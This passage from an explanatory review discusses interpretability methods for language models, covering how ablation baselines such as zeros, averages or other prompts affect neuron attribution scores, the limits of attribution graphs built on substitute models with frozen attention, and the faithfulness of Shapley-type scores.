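| Average over many prompts | A fixed typical value that may never occur | Zero |
| Value from a random prompt | An ordinary case, as in counterfactual Shapley values | Zero |
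| Value from a chosen prompt | One specific alternative | Zero |

Yavuz also shows how much the choice of replacement value can matter. A small model answered questions about capitals by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin between the options by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, so the 12 neurons passed by the usual standards. But when Yavuz instead replaced their values with those from other capital questions, the margin barely moved, because the neurons had nearly the same values for every question.

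These neurons resemble the oxygen in a forest fire. The answer depends on them, but they don't explain why the model chose Paris over Stockholm. Counterfactual Shapley values would give them a score near zero if the comparison cases were other capital questions. The neurons might vary more and score higher if the comparison cases included prompts of every kind. Causal normality also depends on which prompts the analyst chooses, since they determine which values count as unusual.

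Setting a value to zero can also have side effects. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a helpful head sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, because the model divides the running total by its size. Using an average can cause problems too. Mueller repeats an example in which two neurons' joint values always lie on a circle, so their average is the center, a state the network never enters. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds that if only one prompt in a dataset is long enough to reach a certain position, the average there is that prompt's own value, so replacing the value with the average changes nothing.

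The choice of baseline doesn't always change the conclusion. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reaches the same findings about whole circuits whether the baseline is zeros or averages. *FlyHack* (2026), which studies a model of a fly's visual system, finds that attributions identify the most important connections under any of three baselines, but that the sizes of the scores are meaningful only for the baseline they were built for.

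### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph scores the links between internal parts as well as the parts themselves. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build one by training a substitute for the network's neurons, made of "features" that people can often interpret. With their best substitute in place, a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. For the one prompt being explained, they add correction terms so that the outputs match exactly, and they freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each attention head draws from each token position. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features.

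The graph therefore explains the substitute model, which can match the original's outputs without sharing its mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the mechanisms match by changing features in the original model. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of one feature on another. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

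Freezing attention leaves some causes out of the attribution graph. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but not to the "Aunt" before it, which caused the model to attend to "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions make some of their graphs essentially useless.

The influence scores can also err in the other direction. They combine the strengths of all paths after dropping the minus signs or the negative links, so a feature whose positive and negative paths cancel can score high even though removing it would change nothing. Such a score still satisfies causal admissibility, because the feature would have an effect if we held one of the paths fixed.

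Attribution is even harder for inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that stay off when the model recognizes a name, which helps explain why it answers, but by default the graph shows only active features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* measures a similar weakness in Shapley-type scores for the internal features of GPT-2 small. When the researchers added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, the scores identified the affected features fairly well (0.79, where 0.5 is chance). When they deleted the emotional word from a sentence, the scores did little better than chance (0.52).

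### What remains untested

None of the language-model studies described here tests an attribution against causal admissibility, explanatory power or causal normality as Lee and colleagues define them. Most of the work on internal parts also uses models far smaller than those now in wide use. A first test would need no new runs, because Yavuz's 4,096 runs per question are enough to calculate the exact Shapley values of 12 neurons against one comparison prompt. Repeating those runs with many ordinary prompts as the comparison would give counterfactual Shapley values and show whether the neurons that seemed important for naming capitals still get a nonzero score.
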